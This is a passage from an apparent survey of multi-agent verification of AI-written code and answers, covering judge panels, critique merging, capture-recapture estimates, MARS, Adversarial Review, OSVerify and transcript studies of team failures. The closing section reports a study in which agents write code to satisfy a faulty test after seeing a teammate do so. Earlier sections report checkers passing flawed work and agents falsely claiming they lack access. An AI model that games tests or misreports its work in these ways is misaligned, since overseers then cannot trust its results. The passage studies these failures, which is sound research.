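Both papers report large gains from specialists, but the gains depend on what the specialists are compared with. Lifshitz and colleagues' largest gains are over a single attempt with no verifier, and Rajan's 39.7-point gain is over an average that includes three agents that caught almost nothing. Compared with the best single checker, Lifshitz and colleagues' varied verifiers gained between one and two points, and Rajan's full team did 3.5 points worse. The tasks also differ. Most of Lifshitz and colleagues' questions had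 short answers, and on programming their verifiers were no better than a reward model. Their verifiers were language models, while Rajan's agents only matched patterns and measured complexity, so Rajan's results may not apply to specialists that can reason about code.

The same verdicts also work better for choosing among candidates than for detecting a defect. Suppose five independent verifiers each approve 95 percent of correct solutions and 75 percent of wrong ones. A majority vote on a single wrong solution accepts it 90 percent of the time. If the verifiers instead review one correct and one wrong solution, and the one with more approvals wins, they choose the correct one about 80 percent of the time, with ties broken at random. Their leniency matters less in the comparison because it raises the scores of both solutions.

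If none of the verifiers can recognise a certain flaw, combining their votes does not help, and a solution with that flaw gets as many approvals as a correct one. Choosing between candidates also requires at least one good candidate. A reviewer who receives a single patch has to decide whether it is good enough without another patch to compare it with.

### Judges with different evidence

Reviewers with different roles may still read the same code with the same knowledge. A team can instead give one judge evidence that the others lack. Shu did this by replacing one of the seven judges of Python programs with a script that ran 20 percent of each problem's official tests and voted based on the result.

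The panel's effective number of votes fell by only 0.04, which could easily be chance, but its accuracy improved. Replacing one vote can change the outcome only if the judges split four to three, as they did on 16.2 percent of the programs. On those programs, the majority was right 62.1 percent of the time and the test result 81.7 percent. Using the test result for every four-to-three split raised overall accuracy from 82.4 to 85.6 percent. An average over all programs can hide this kind of benefit, because most programs are unaffected.

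In one such split, a program used a short formula to count the numbers of a given length that start or end with 1. Four judges rejected the formula, and one gave its own mistaken derivation. The formula was correct, and the program passed when the script ran it.

The tests did even better without the panel, judging 87.6 percent of the programs correctly. But Shu's tests had an unusual advantage because they were part of the official tests that determined which programs counted as correct. They could miss a defect but could never reject a correct program, whereas tests written by a model sometimes do. Replacing one judge could not have corrected about two thirds of the panel's errors, because those votes were not close.

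Because of those lopsided errors, a panel's verdict should be checked even when the judges agree. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, studied such errors in a panel of three small models that judged factual claims. The researchers took true claims from a fact-checking dataset and changed a number or a name in each. When a number was wrong, all three judges accepted the same false claim 3.1 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and when a name was wrong, 18.1 times as often.

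The correlation between judges was about the same in both cases, at 0.40 and 0.37. The ratios may differ so much because they also depend on how often each judge errs. For two judges who each accept a share $p$ of false claims, the formula for joint errors gives a ratio of $1+\varphi(1-p)/p$. At a correlation of 0.4, the ratio is 1.4 if each judge accepts half of the false claims. It rises to 4.6 if each accepts one in ten, even though both judges then rarely accept the same false claim.

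Zhou and Lin then gave the same three judges a trusted reference text for each claim. The judges no longer accepted any false claim unanimously. This is a best case, because the references were chosen to contain the relevant facts. When a search program supplied the references, the panel accepted fewer false claims than it did without references but rejected more true ones.

Looking up references for every claim can be expensive, so Zhou and Lin first test the panel on a sample of false claims. If the judges tend to miss the same ones, the system checks every claim the majority accepts against a reference, even when the vote is unanimous. Otherwise, it relies on the panel's verdicts. In a test on false claims deliberately made easier, relying on the panel avoided reference lookups for about 28 percent of the claims and raised the share of false claims accepted by only 0.4 percentage points.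 The initial test needs labelled examples, and a team has to repeat it when the kind of claim changes.

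## Combining critiques: matching findings, reviewing the review, and adjudication

A program can tally a panel's verdicts directly, but not its critiques, because two reviewers may describe the same defect in different ways. Someone first has to decide which findings match and which are true.

### Five findings and one bug

Take the first version of the trimmed-mean function again:

```python
def trimmed_mean(scores):
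    kept = sorted(scores)[1:-1]
    return sum(kept) / len(kept)
```

Its only bug is that it crashes when the list has fewer than three scores. Suppose two reviewers report the following:

| Reviewer | Line | Finding | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Crashes when the list has two scores | critical |
| A | 3 | Crashes when the list has one score | critical |
| A | 3 | Crashes when the list is empty | minor |
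| B | 2 | Does not check for at least three scores | 2 of 5 |
| B | 2 | Reorders the caller's list | 4 of 5 |

Four of the five findings describe the same bug. Reviewer A reported it as three findings, one for each length of list. Reviewer B cited line 2, where the check is missing, and reviewer A cited line 3, where the crash happens. The fifth finding is false. The severity ratings don't help, since "critical" and "2 of 5" belong to different scales and reviewer B gave the false finding the higher of its two ratings.

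Merging the two critiques takes five steps:

1. Split each critique into findings, each with one alleged defect, its location and its effect.
2. Match the findings that describe the same defect. A program can compare line numbers or wording, or a model can judge whether a single fix would resolve both.
3. Combine the duplicates into one entry, with the best evidence and a record of who reported it.
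4. Rate every entry on the same severity scale.
5. Keep every entry (the union), only those that both reviewers reported (the overlap), or only those that survive a check.

Matching findings by whether a single fix would resolve both leaves two entries, the crash and the reordering. The union then passes the reordering, a false finding, to the writer. The overlap contains only the crash, and so does the list of findings that pass a check, such as running the function on two scores. Matching by line number also leaves two entries, but one of them combines reviewer B's true finding with the false one. Neither entry has support from both reviewers, so the overlap is empty and omits the real bug.

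Even with good matching, keeping only the findings that appear in both reviews discards many real errors. In Song's experiment, fewer than half of the planted errors found by either Claude or GPT-5.4 appeared in both reviews. Checking each finding from either review can keep most of the real errors and still remove false alarms, which is why some commercial review systems include a verification step.

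### How the matching rule changes a score

Researchers who evaluate reviewers have the same difficulty, because they must match findings to a list of known defects. Suppose the list places the trimmed-mean bug on line 2, where the developer later added the missing check. The table shows each reviewer's F1, which combines the share of known defects it found with the share of its findings that match a known defect.

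| Matching rule | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Same line | 0% | 100% |
| Same defect | 100% | 67% |
| Same defect, with duplicates counted as wrong | 50% | 67% |

Matching findings by line gives reviewer A no credit and gives reviewer B credit for a false finding. Matching them by defect puts reviewer A ahead, but penalising duplicates puts reviewer B ahead again.

Scores also depend on where the list of flaws comes from. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) measures reviewers against the vulnerabilities found by Snyk Code, a commercial security scanner, so Snyk Code scores 100 percent in every category. Claude Opus 4.6 matched all of Snyk Code's findings on command injection but only 8 percent of those on missing resource limits. A real flaw that only Claude noticed could not raise its score on this measure.

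Pooling the valid findings of several reviewers produces a less one-sided list of flaws. *PRISM* (2026) does this for reviews of scientific papers. The AI system Reviewer2 found 64 percent of the critical flaws in the pool, compared with 31 percent for human reviews. The pool leaves out any flaw that nobody reported, so both figures may overstate how much the reviewers caught. At least 3.6 percent of the flaws Reviewer2 alleged were invalid, as were at least 16.2 percent of those alleged by another system, CycleReviewer.

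### Estimating how many defects nobody found

The overlap between two reviews can help estimate how many problems both missed. The method, capture-recapture, comes from biology. Biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch a second sample. If many animals in the second sample are marked, the population is probably small. In 1992, researchers at Bell Labs applied the method to software inspections, treating each inspector's findings as a catch.

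El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, explain the calculation. Suppose one reviewer finds 6 defects, another finds 5, and 3 are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's defects. If it also found half of all the defects, its 5 findings imply a total of 10. In general,

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{6 \times 5}{3} = 10,$$

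where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers found by each reviewer and $m$ is the number found by both. The reviewers found 8 different defects between them, so about 2 should remain. A version by the statistician Douglas Chapman corrects for small samples and also works when there is no overlap:

$$\hat N = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1}-1 = \frac{7 \times 6}{4}-1 = 9.5.$$

A team can use the estimate to decide whether to inspect the code again. El Emam and Laitenberger cite a literature review in which inspections found an average of 57 percent of the defects in code and design documents. In their own simulations of two-person inspections, Chapman's version of the estimate led to the best decisions, and it did better than a policy of never inspecting again.

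The calculation assumes that the reviewers find defects independently and that every defect is equally easy to find. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the chances that the two reviewers find defect $i$. With $N$ defects, the estimate is roughly

$$\hat N \approx N\,\frac{\bar a\,\bar b}{\overline{ab}},$$

where the bars are averages over all the defects. If the same defects are easy for both reviewers, the average product $\overline{ab}$ is larger than the product of the averages, and the estimate is too low. Suppose a program has 20 defects. Each reviewer has a 60 percent chance of finding any of the 10 easy ones and a 10 percent chance of finding any of the 10 hard ones. On average, each reviewer finds 7 and they share 3.7, which gives an estimate of 7 × 7 / 3.7, or about 13. Defects that neither reviewer can see don't affect the estimate at all.

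Song's experiment tests the formula on language models, because the number of planted errors is known. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. From these counts, the formula gives a total of 102, but Song had planted 150.

Studies of human inspectors found the same bias. According to *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models*, estimates tended to be too low in real software inspections, especially with fewer than four inspectors. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also report underestimates and attribute them to assumptions that software development does not fully satisfy. Language models may lower the estimates further by reporting only some of the defects in a file that has many. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B found 94 percent of the vulnerabilities in C files that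 had one each, but only 46 percent in files with nine. If two reviewers both stop after the same four obvious flaws, the formula gives an estimate of four even if the file has more.

Other problems make the estimate too high or unstable. Here is how the example changes:

| Change to the example | Findings | Shared | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 and 5 | 3 | 10 |
| The matching step misses one shared defect | 6 and 5 | 2 | 15 |
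| The matching step wrongly joins two different defects | 6 and 5 | 4 | 7.5 |
| A check removes two false findings from the first review | 4 and 5 | 3 | 6.7 |
| The reviewers have different specialties | 6 and 5 | 1 | 30 |

Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, compare false findings to the "ghost" animals created by errors in genetic identification. Ghosts inflate the estimate because they add to the count but never appear in the overlap between lists. If one list is complete and correct, the estimate equals the true number divided by the other list's precision, the share of its entries that are correct. In their lists of where a large computer-checked proof used its definitions, a text search with 81.8 percent precision produced an estimate 1.22 times the true number.

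*A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* warns that capture-recapture estimates can be extremely high or low. A high estimate based on checked and carefully matched findings is a reason for another review, unless the reviewers were looking for different things. A low estimate is weak evidence that the code is clean, because the estimate can also be low when reviewers all miss the same defects.

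### Leaving the merge to a meta-reviewer

*MARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced an alternative to debate that uses less computation. A language model acting as meta-reviewer merges the critiques, removing duplicates and settling conflicts. It then sends the author agent a single set of suggestions, so that the author doesn't have to sort through repetitive or contradictory comments.

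In one example, the author made a mistake in a word problem about the weights of four dogs, and both reviewers rejected the answer. One noticed that the author had changed a given weight from 10 pounds to 5/11, while the other said only that the calculations were wrong. The meta-reviewer told the author to correct the calculation, and the author then got the right answer. A vote would have counted the two rejections equally, though only one explained the mistake.

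Wang and colleagues compared MARS with debate and simpler methods on five models, the newest being Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows their results averaged over all five.

| | GPQA (graduate science) | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | Tokens per GPQA question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 39.4% | 73.8% | 82.5% | 707 |
| Vote on several answers | 41.7% | 74.9% | 85.1% | 2,788 |
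| Debate | 44.2% | 75.7% | 85.9% | 14,010 |
| MARS | 45.2% | 76.4% | 86.1% | 6,027 |

MARS used less than half as many tokens as debate on GPQA, with similar accuracy. Their accuracy differed by about a point or less, which could be chance, because each model answered only 100 questions per benchmark in each of three runs. MARS was more accurate than voting but used more than twice as many tokens. Voting with the same number of tokens might have closed some of the gap.

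Giving the reviewers different personalities, such as conservative or aggressive, lowered the accuracy of all five models on GPQA and GSM8K, but raised the accuracy of three on MMLU. Aggressive reviewers often criticised correct answers, which confused the meta-reviewer and led to unnecessary changes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that even without such personalities, a mistaken meta-reviewer can lead the author agent to abandon a correct answer.

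### Reviewing the review

The reviewers in MARS never challenge one another. In Adversarial Review, Qiu and Gill's method, a critic checks the reviewer's work before the main agent acts on it. The critic receives the original request, the code and the review, and checks whether every issue in the review is a real bug and whether the reviewer missed any. It then agrees or disagrees, and the reviewer can respond.

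Each time the main agent revises the code, a new review begins. The process stops when, on the first pass of a review, the reviewer and critic agree that the code has no flaws.

Qiu and Gill compared this method with five others on 105 LiveCodeBench problems, 57 of them hard. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one of the other methods, the agent criticises and revises its own code. In two more, the main agent revises its code once, after one or two separate reviews.

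| Method | Agents | Problems solved | Hard problems solved, of 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| Self-review | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 |
| Two reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 43 |

The paper's text also gives MARS scores of 85 percent and 43 hard problems, but the table's figures fit the five-point gap that Qiu and Gill describe.

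The methods differ by only a few problems. The percentages correspond to about 91 problems solved for Adversarial Review, 86 for MARS and 79 to 81 for the rest. Even if Adversarial Review solved every problem that MARS solved and five more, two equally good methods would produce a split at least that lopsided by chance about 6 percent of the time. Its lead of about ten problems over a single reviewer is stronger evidence, but the critic may not account for the whole lead, because the main agent could revise its code repeatedly under Adversarial Review and only once with a single reviewer. A fairer test would give the single reviewer as many rounds.

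### False agreement on real pull requests

Qiu and Gill then tested the reviews themselves on SWE-PRBench, a set of 100 real pull requests. GPT-5.2 matched the agents' comments to those of human reviewers. Without the main agent's revisions, Adversarial Review had the lowest F1, at 0.457, compared with 0.495 for one reviewer, 0.501 for MARS and 0.503 for two reviewers.

Two cases suggest why. In the first, the reviewer reported one real bug and two or three tentative concerns. The critic endorsed them all and added another speculative bug. A formatting step then turned each concern into a separate comment, and GPT-5.2 judged three of the five comments to be fabricated. In the second case, the reviewer approved the change, but the critic objected, citing a bug that Qiu and Gill confirmed by hand. The reviewer dismissed the objection without citing any code, and the critic gave in. The final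 review therefore left out the bug, which MARS caught.

Qiu and Gill call this false consensus. The protocol ended when the agents agreed, so a confident reply could settle a dispute without evidence. They rewrote the prompts so that the critic had to choose one of three responses:

- It can agree, in which case the reviewer keeps every finding.
- It can cite specific code that contradicts a finding. The reviewer must then revise or drop that finding.
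- It can raise a doubt without such evidence. The reviewer must then cite code that confirms the bug, or cite code that refutes it and drop the finding.

The new prompts raised F1 to 0.533, the highest of the methods tested. However, Qiu and Gill wrote them after studying failures on the same benchmark and did not revise the other methods in the same way. The lead over two independent reviewers was only 0.03, so it might not hold on new pull requests. The score also measures resemblance to human reviews, so a valid comment that the human reviewer didn't make can count as an error.

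Requiring a citation is still useful because another agent or a script can look up the cited code. But that code may not support the objection, and nothing in the protocol independently checks whether it does.

Qiu and Gill ran the original version, without the citation rule, on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 75.2 percent of them, compared with 72.6 percent for MARS and 71.6 percent without review. That is 18 more tasks than without review, using about 4.5 times as many tokens.

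The review could improve a repair or break it. In the plotting library matplotlib, a function that cleared a chart also erased settings that hid some of its labels. The other two methods tried to restore the settings afterward, and their repairs failed the tests. The Adversarial Review critic noticed the reviewer making the same mistake, and the main agent changed the function to keep the settings. In the astronomy library astropy, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a function that the request did not mention. The critic did not object that this was outside the task, and the main agent added code to handle it. That repair failed the tests, while the agent working without review had passed with a smaller change.

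### Voting on one error at a time

Once a critique has been split into findings, several judges can vote on each one. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents OSVerify, a system that uses this idea to filter AI-written mathematical proofs before human experts read them. It is designed to reject as many invalid proofs as possible while rejecting very few valid ones, since valid solutions to hard problems are rare.

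The first part of OSVerify, the proposer, looks for possible errors. A model splits the proof in two, then splits each half again if the pieces are long enough. The proposer examines the whole proof and each piece separately, always with the complete proof in its context. It is meant to find as many errors as possible, so it also produces false alarms.

The second part, the validator, receives the proof and one alleged error. It decides whether the error is false, real but minor, or serious enough to invalidate the proof. OSVerify asks for this judgement 16 times and records the share of votes for "serious". A proof's score is the highest share that any of its alleged errors receives:

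$$s = \max_{e}\; \frac{\text{votes that error } e \text{ is serious}}{16}.$$

If three alleged errors receive 2, 14 and 5 votes, the score is 14/16, or 0.875. OSVerify rejects the proof if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

All 16 votes answer the same question, so they can be counted together. Taking the highest share also makes duplicates less harmful. If the proposer describes the second error again in other words and that version gets 13 votes, the score doesn't change. But more proposals give false alarms more chances to reach the threshold. If a valid proof has five false alarms and each independently has a 2 percent chance of reaching the threshold, OSVerify rejects the proof almost 10 percent of the time.

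Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with 16 votes on whether the whole proof was valid. The table shows the share of invalid proofs that each method rejected while wrongly rejecting at most 5 percent of valid ones. The last column shows results with a validator trained to tell serious errors from minor and false ones.

| | Votes on the whole proof | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
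| Putnam100, gpt-oss-120b | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify, gpt-oss-120b | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval, gpt-oss-120b | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |
| Putnam100, GPT-5 mini | 58.1% | 82.9% | |
| Hard2Verify, GPT-5 mini | 82.9% | 85.7% | |
| FirstProof-Eval, GPT-5 mini | 42.6% | 60.0% | |

With gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify reduced the invalid proofs left for experts by an average of 46 percent, or 57 percent with the trained validator. If one proof in 20 were valid, then at the Putnam100 rates experts would read about 13 proofs for each valid one after ordinary voting, 7 after OSVerify, and 3 after OSVerify with the trained validator.

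The difference between proposing and validating also matters for vetoes. Nie and colleagues tested a rule that rejected a proof if any of the 16 judges objected to it. On Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval, this rule exceeded even a 10 percent limit on rejecting valid proofs. OSVerify also rejects a proof over a single error, but only after repeated votes have confirmed that error.

This takes a lot of computation. On 200 Hard2Verify proofs, OSVerify proposed 672 errors and used an estimated 187,000 tokens per proof, about half of them for validation. But the extra computation does not explain its advantage. With about 128,000 tokens per proof on Putnam100, it rejected 86.2 percent of invalid proofs, compared with 41.4 percent for voting on the whole proof. Adding more votes on the whole proof helped little.

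Results might be somewhat worse in practice, because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold using the same proofs they used to measure performance. A team would have to set the threshold in advance, using proofs already known to be valid. The validator also can't vote on an error that the proposer missed. On Hard2Verify, training the validator did not help because the untrained one already confirmed nearly all the invalid proofs in which the proposer had found a serious error.

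With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, but the papers' main conclusions held after corrections. None of the tests involved code review. A code validator could run the program to check many findings, such as the alleged crash on short lists, but would have to read the code to judge others.

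### What sways an adjudicator

An adjudicator that reads every critique together also sees how many agents support each view and how well they argue. Both could affect the decision in experiments by Ko and colleagues, where one agent integrated the answers of five peers. The adjudicator was o4-mini, a reasoning model, which answered questions about people of different races while GPT-4o played the misleading peers. When a question gave no evidence for choosing either person, the correct answer was "unknown", and o4-mini was right 98.6 percent of the time with two misleading peers, 66.8 percent with three and 27.8 percent with five. When the question contained the evidence needed to answer it, accuracy with five misleading peers was 71.7 percent, so clear evidence only partly protected the adjudicator from a unanimous group.

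Stronger peers could be more misleading. Qwen2.5 7B answered 29.9 percent of difficult knowledge questions correctly when three copies of itself argued for a wrong answer. Accuracy fell to 22.6 percent when the larger Qwen2.5 14B made the arguments, and was 25.2 percent when GPT-4o did. Ko and colleagues suggest that arguments from a model's own family may sway it more, but GPT-4o lowered accuracy slightly more than Qwen2.5 14B on the social-bias questions.

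On the knowledge questions, Qwen2.5 14B also became less accurate when its misleading peers claimed expertise or presented their case as formal logic. Expanding a single misleading peer's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs lowered the model's accuracy on some questions by about 10 percentage points.

The prompts may have made the adjudicators more deferential than they would be in a review system. Each adjudicator was required to choose an answer "based on the responses generated by other agents" and not to explain its reasoning. All the misleading peers also argued for the same wrong answer. Honest reviewers would not usually coordinate like this, but they can also agree on a wrong answer if they all misread a request.

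In their version of MARS, Qiu and Gill instruct the meta-reviewer to weigh evidence instead of counting votes, and warn it that a confident reviewer may be wrong. They did not test whether these instructions make a difference. The OSVerify validator sees only one alleged error at a time, so it can't be influenced by how many reviewers reported that error, though a long or authoritative description could still mislead it.

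## Transcript studies of how checking fails inside agent teams

A team's pass rate measures how often its final program was right, but not what went wrong when it failed. The tester may never have run the program, or may have reported a bug that the coder ignored. Researchers can distinguish these cases by reading transcripts, which record every agent's messages and actions during a run. Transcripts are weaker evidence about causes, because fixing the mistake that a reader notices might not have changed the outcome. They also show how common a failure is only in the runs that researchers chose to read.

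### Fourteen ways to fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) contains the list of failures that most later studies start from. Human experts read about 150 transcripts and grouped the problems they saw into 14 failure modes. A language model then applied the list to more than 1,600 transcripts from seven open-source systems. These included ChatDev and MetaGPT, which date from 2023 and simulate software companies, HyperAgent, which repairs software, and Magentic-One, a general assistant. The agents ran on models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 families, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama, all of which are now old.

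To test the definitions, three people labelled the same transcripts separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the wording. They reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's o1, which did the bulk labelling, agreed with the human labels with a kappa of 0.77.

People can therefore apply the agreed definitions consistently, but finding the origin of a failure is harder. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators marked the agent mainly responsible for each failure and the step where it began. Before discussion, their agreement on a similar scale was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step.

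The last column below gives each mode's share of all the labels that Cemri and colleagues' method assigned.

| Category | Failure mode | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task | The result breaks a requirement in the request | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role | An agent acts outside its assigned job | 1.5% |
| | Repeating steps | Agents redo finished work | 15.7% |
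| | Losing history | An agent forgets recent messages | 2.8% |
| | Not knowing when to stop | Agents continue after the work is finished | 12.4% |
| Working together | Conversation reset | The discussion restarts and loses its progress | 2.2% |
| | Not asking | An agent guesses when a request is unclear | 6.8% |
| | Derailment | The team drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | An agent doesn't pass on something important | 0.8% |
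| | Ignoring input | An agent disregards what another one told it | 1.9% |
| | Reasoning and action differ | An agent does something other than what it concluded | 13.2% |
| Verification | Stopping early | The team finishes before the work is complete | 6.2% |
| | Missing or partial check | Nobody checks the result, or the check omits something important | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect check | An agent checks the result but passes an error | 9.1% |

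One run can have several labels, so the table doesn't mean that checkers wrongly approved 9.1 percent of the results. Checking can also fail in ways that the three verification modes, which total 23.5 percent, don't cover. For example, if a tester reports a bug and the coder ignores it, the label is "ignoring input". If a reviewer works out that a program is wrong but still approves it, the closest label is the mismatch between reasoning and action.

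### A chess game that compiled

One example of an incorrect check comes from a ChatDev run that was supposed to produce a chess game. The checking agent confirmed that the programmer's code compiled, but did not run the game or compare its behaviour with the rules of chess. The team delivered a program that accepted badly formed moves.

Compiling shows only that a computer can read the code, so a program that lets a rook move diagonally can still compile. The rules of chess are public and precise, so the checker could have tried a few illegal moves without asking the user. A pass rate would count this run as one failure, but the transcript also shows that the team had a checker and that it used the wrong standard.

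Cemri and colleagues changed ChatDev so that a run could end only after a senior agent confirmed that the team had dealt with all the reviews. The share of correct programs rose from 25.0 to 40.6 percent on their own small set of programming tasks, but only from 89.6 to 91.5 percent on HumanEval. Clearer role instructions alone had raised the share on their own tasks to 34.4 percent. Even with the final check, most programs for those tasks still failed.

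They also found verification failures in runs that succeeded. A careless check does no harm when the program is already correct, so counting careless checks in failed runs can't show how many of the failures those checks caused.

### What later transcripts add

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same 14 failure modes to investigations by agents using newer models. The frequency of incorrect checks differed more between failed and successful runs than that of any other mode. Incorrect checks appeared in 66 percent of failed runs and 14 percent of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, 83 and 43 percent with Kimi K2, and 94 and 50 percent with GPT-OSS-120B. Part of this gap follows from the definition, because an agent that approves a wrong final answer has checked it incorrectly.

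Smaller mistakes are common even when a team succeeds. In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) looked for local errors that did not decide a run's outcome on their own, using 1,048 of Cemri and colleagues' transcripts and 780 more from web research. They found at least one such error in 54.3 percent of successful runs and 75.2 percent of failed ones.

When an agent dealt with an error, it was usually its own. Agents corrected 20.3 percent of their own errors and worked around another 14.3 percent. A managing agent dealt with 9.8 percent, and another ordinary agent repaired just 1.4 percent (42 of 3,044). The last figure is weak evidence about dedicated reviewers, since only 34 of the errors came from ChatDev and MetaGPT combined.

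After reading the transcripts, Huang and colleagues restored failed runs to the point of an error, replaced the faulty step with a corrected one, and let the agents continue. For comparison, they also continued from the same point with the error left in. In MetaGPT runs on general-knowledge questions, 47.2 percent of failed runs succeeded with the correction and 1.0 percent without it. In one set of mathematics runs, the figures were 49.4 and 42.1 percent, so most of the apparent benefit of the correction came from trying again. On two sets of harder web tasks, the correction made no clear difference.

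This is better evidence of causes than a transcript alone, but the corrections came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may have been stronger than the models in the teams. On a multiple-choice question, a step corrected by a stronger model may nearly give away the answer.

Recent models can still accept each other's claims without checking them. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) examined more than 2,500 runs with models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. The agents represented different people or organisations and held private files. Agents sometimes repeated a peer's calculation, but no agent in any run went back to a source to check a peer's factual claim. When an agent wrongly reported that it had no access to something, its peers accepted this and stopped trying.

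This result is partly due to the private files, because an agent often could not open the documents its peer was describing. Code reviewers usually share a codebase and can check the code themselves. The final score could hide the missing check, since a team that relied on an untested claim got full credit if the claim was true.

### Debates that ended in a wrong answer

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied discussion more closely, using 7,300 debates on finance, medicine, ethics, general knowledge, multistep questions and programming. Most debates had three, five or seven agents and a limit of five rounds. The agents ran on open models ranging from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS-120B.

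Of these debates, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. Pitre and colleagues kept the 3,211 that lasted more than one round. The small model GPT-5.4-nano summarised what went wrong in each and proposed labels, which the researchers organised into six categories. They also had three people annotate each of 200 failed debates. When those people described the problems in their own words, 93.4 percent of the errors they identified fitted one of the detailed labels.

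The researchers later labelled 500 successful debates for comparison. The last two columns below cover the six subjects other than programming, with the failed debates weighted to match the mix of subjects in the successful ones.

| Category | Example | All failed debates | Successful, six subjects | Failed, six subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Keeping a wrong interpretation after a correction | 95% | 37% | 94% |
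| Consensus | Agreeing before anyone checks the answer | 83% | 51% | 93% |
| Coordination | A moderator picks the wrong answer | 53% | 14% | 53% |
| Tools and evidence | Ignoring the result of a calculation | 45% | 39% | 38% |
| Reasoning | Misreading the question | 43% | 35% | 35% |
| Communication | Leaving a weak argument unchallenged | 14% | 35% | 18% |

Pitre and colleagues conclude that recovering from mistakes separates successful debates from failed ones more than avoiding mistakes does. Reasoning errors, for instance, were equally common in both. But the 95 percent figure is almost inevitable because it comes only from failed debates, and any debate that contains a mistake and ends with a wrong answer has failed to recover.

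The failed and successful debates were also labelled differently. For failed debates, the model was told that the outcome was wrong and had to explain why. For successful ones, it was not told the outcome and could report no errors. Pitre and colleagues think this difference explains why communication errors look more common in successful debates, and they interpret only the large gaps. The model labelled premature consensus in 71 percent of failed debates and 20 percent of successful ones. That gap may be partly real, but its size is uncertain.

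Dropping the 332 failures that ended after one round removes the clearest examples of correlated errors from the sample, because in those cases all the agents immediately agreed on a wrong answer.

### How errors spread and how teams recover

New errors peaked in the second round, when agents first saw one another's answers. After that, reasoning errors became less common and teams more often agreed prematurely, similar to the false agreement between reviewer and critic in Qiu and Gill's system. Teams that agreed too early later ignored a correction in 16.5 percent of debates, 1.62 times the rate in debates that had reached the same round without early agreement. Hard questions might produce both problems, so the order of events doesn't prove that early agreement caused teams to ignore corrections.

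Counting only failures makes discussion look worse than it was. Pitre and colleagues also tracked majorities across successful and failed debates together, and their figures give fix and break rates like those for code review:

| Subject | First majority right | Final answer right | Wrong majorities fixed | Right majorities lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA (finance) | 36.8% | 47.7% | 20% | 5% |
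| HotpotQA (multistep questions) | 41.3% | 61.3% | 42% | 12% |
| MuSiQue (multistep questions) | 21.1% | 35.6% | 21% | 8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 54.3% | 66.0% | 29% | 3% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 7.2% | 63.0% | 61% | 5% |
| Ethics | 70.5% | 61.5% | 11% | 17% |

Final answers were more accurate than the first majority in five of the six subjects. In the sixth, ethics, the first majority was usually right and the debates made the results worse overall. The medical result is suspicious, because 7.2 percent is worse than guessing on a multiple-choice test. Agents often answered "unknown" on these questions, so much of that gain may come from agents that finally gave an answer. The other gains could come from making a second attempt rather than from the discussion, as they did in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments.

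Agents that started with the right answer but were outnumbered prevailed less often in larger teams. The team ended up with their answer about 41 percent of the time with three agents, 22 percent with five and 12 percent with seven. One dissenter faces two opponents in a team of three but may face six in a team of seven.

Pitre and colleagues also compared teams that answered the same questions and differed in only one respect. These comparisons are better evidence of what causes failures than the labels are. Giving agents access to source material cut the failure rate on multistep questions from 74.6 to 36.4 percent. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect, perhaps because agents tend to lose their separate points of view as they talk.

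### When agents see a teammate cheat

An agent that reads its peers' work also learns what the system accepts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how this affects agents, using 17 experiments and 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the test, or stop and report the problem. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the faulty test, and Vaid counted doing so as cheating.

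Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, each agent could open a file showing its teammates' programs, where any program that passed the visible tests was automatically labeled "accepted". Of the agents that saw a cheating program labeled "accepted", 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

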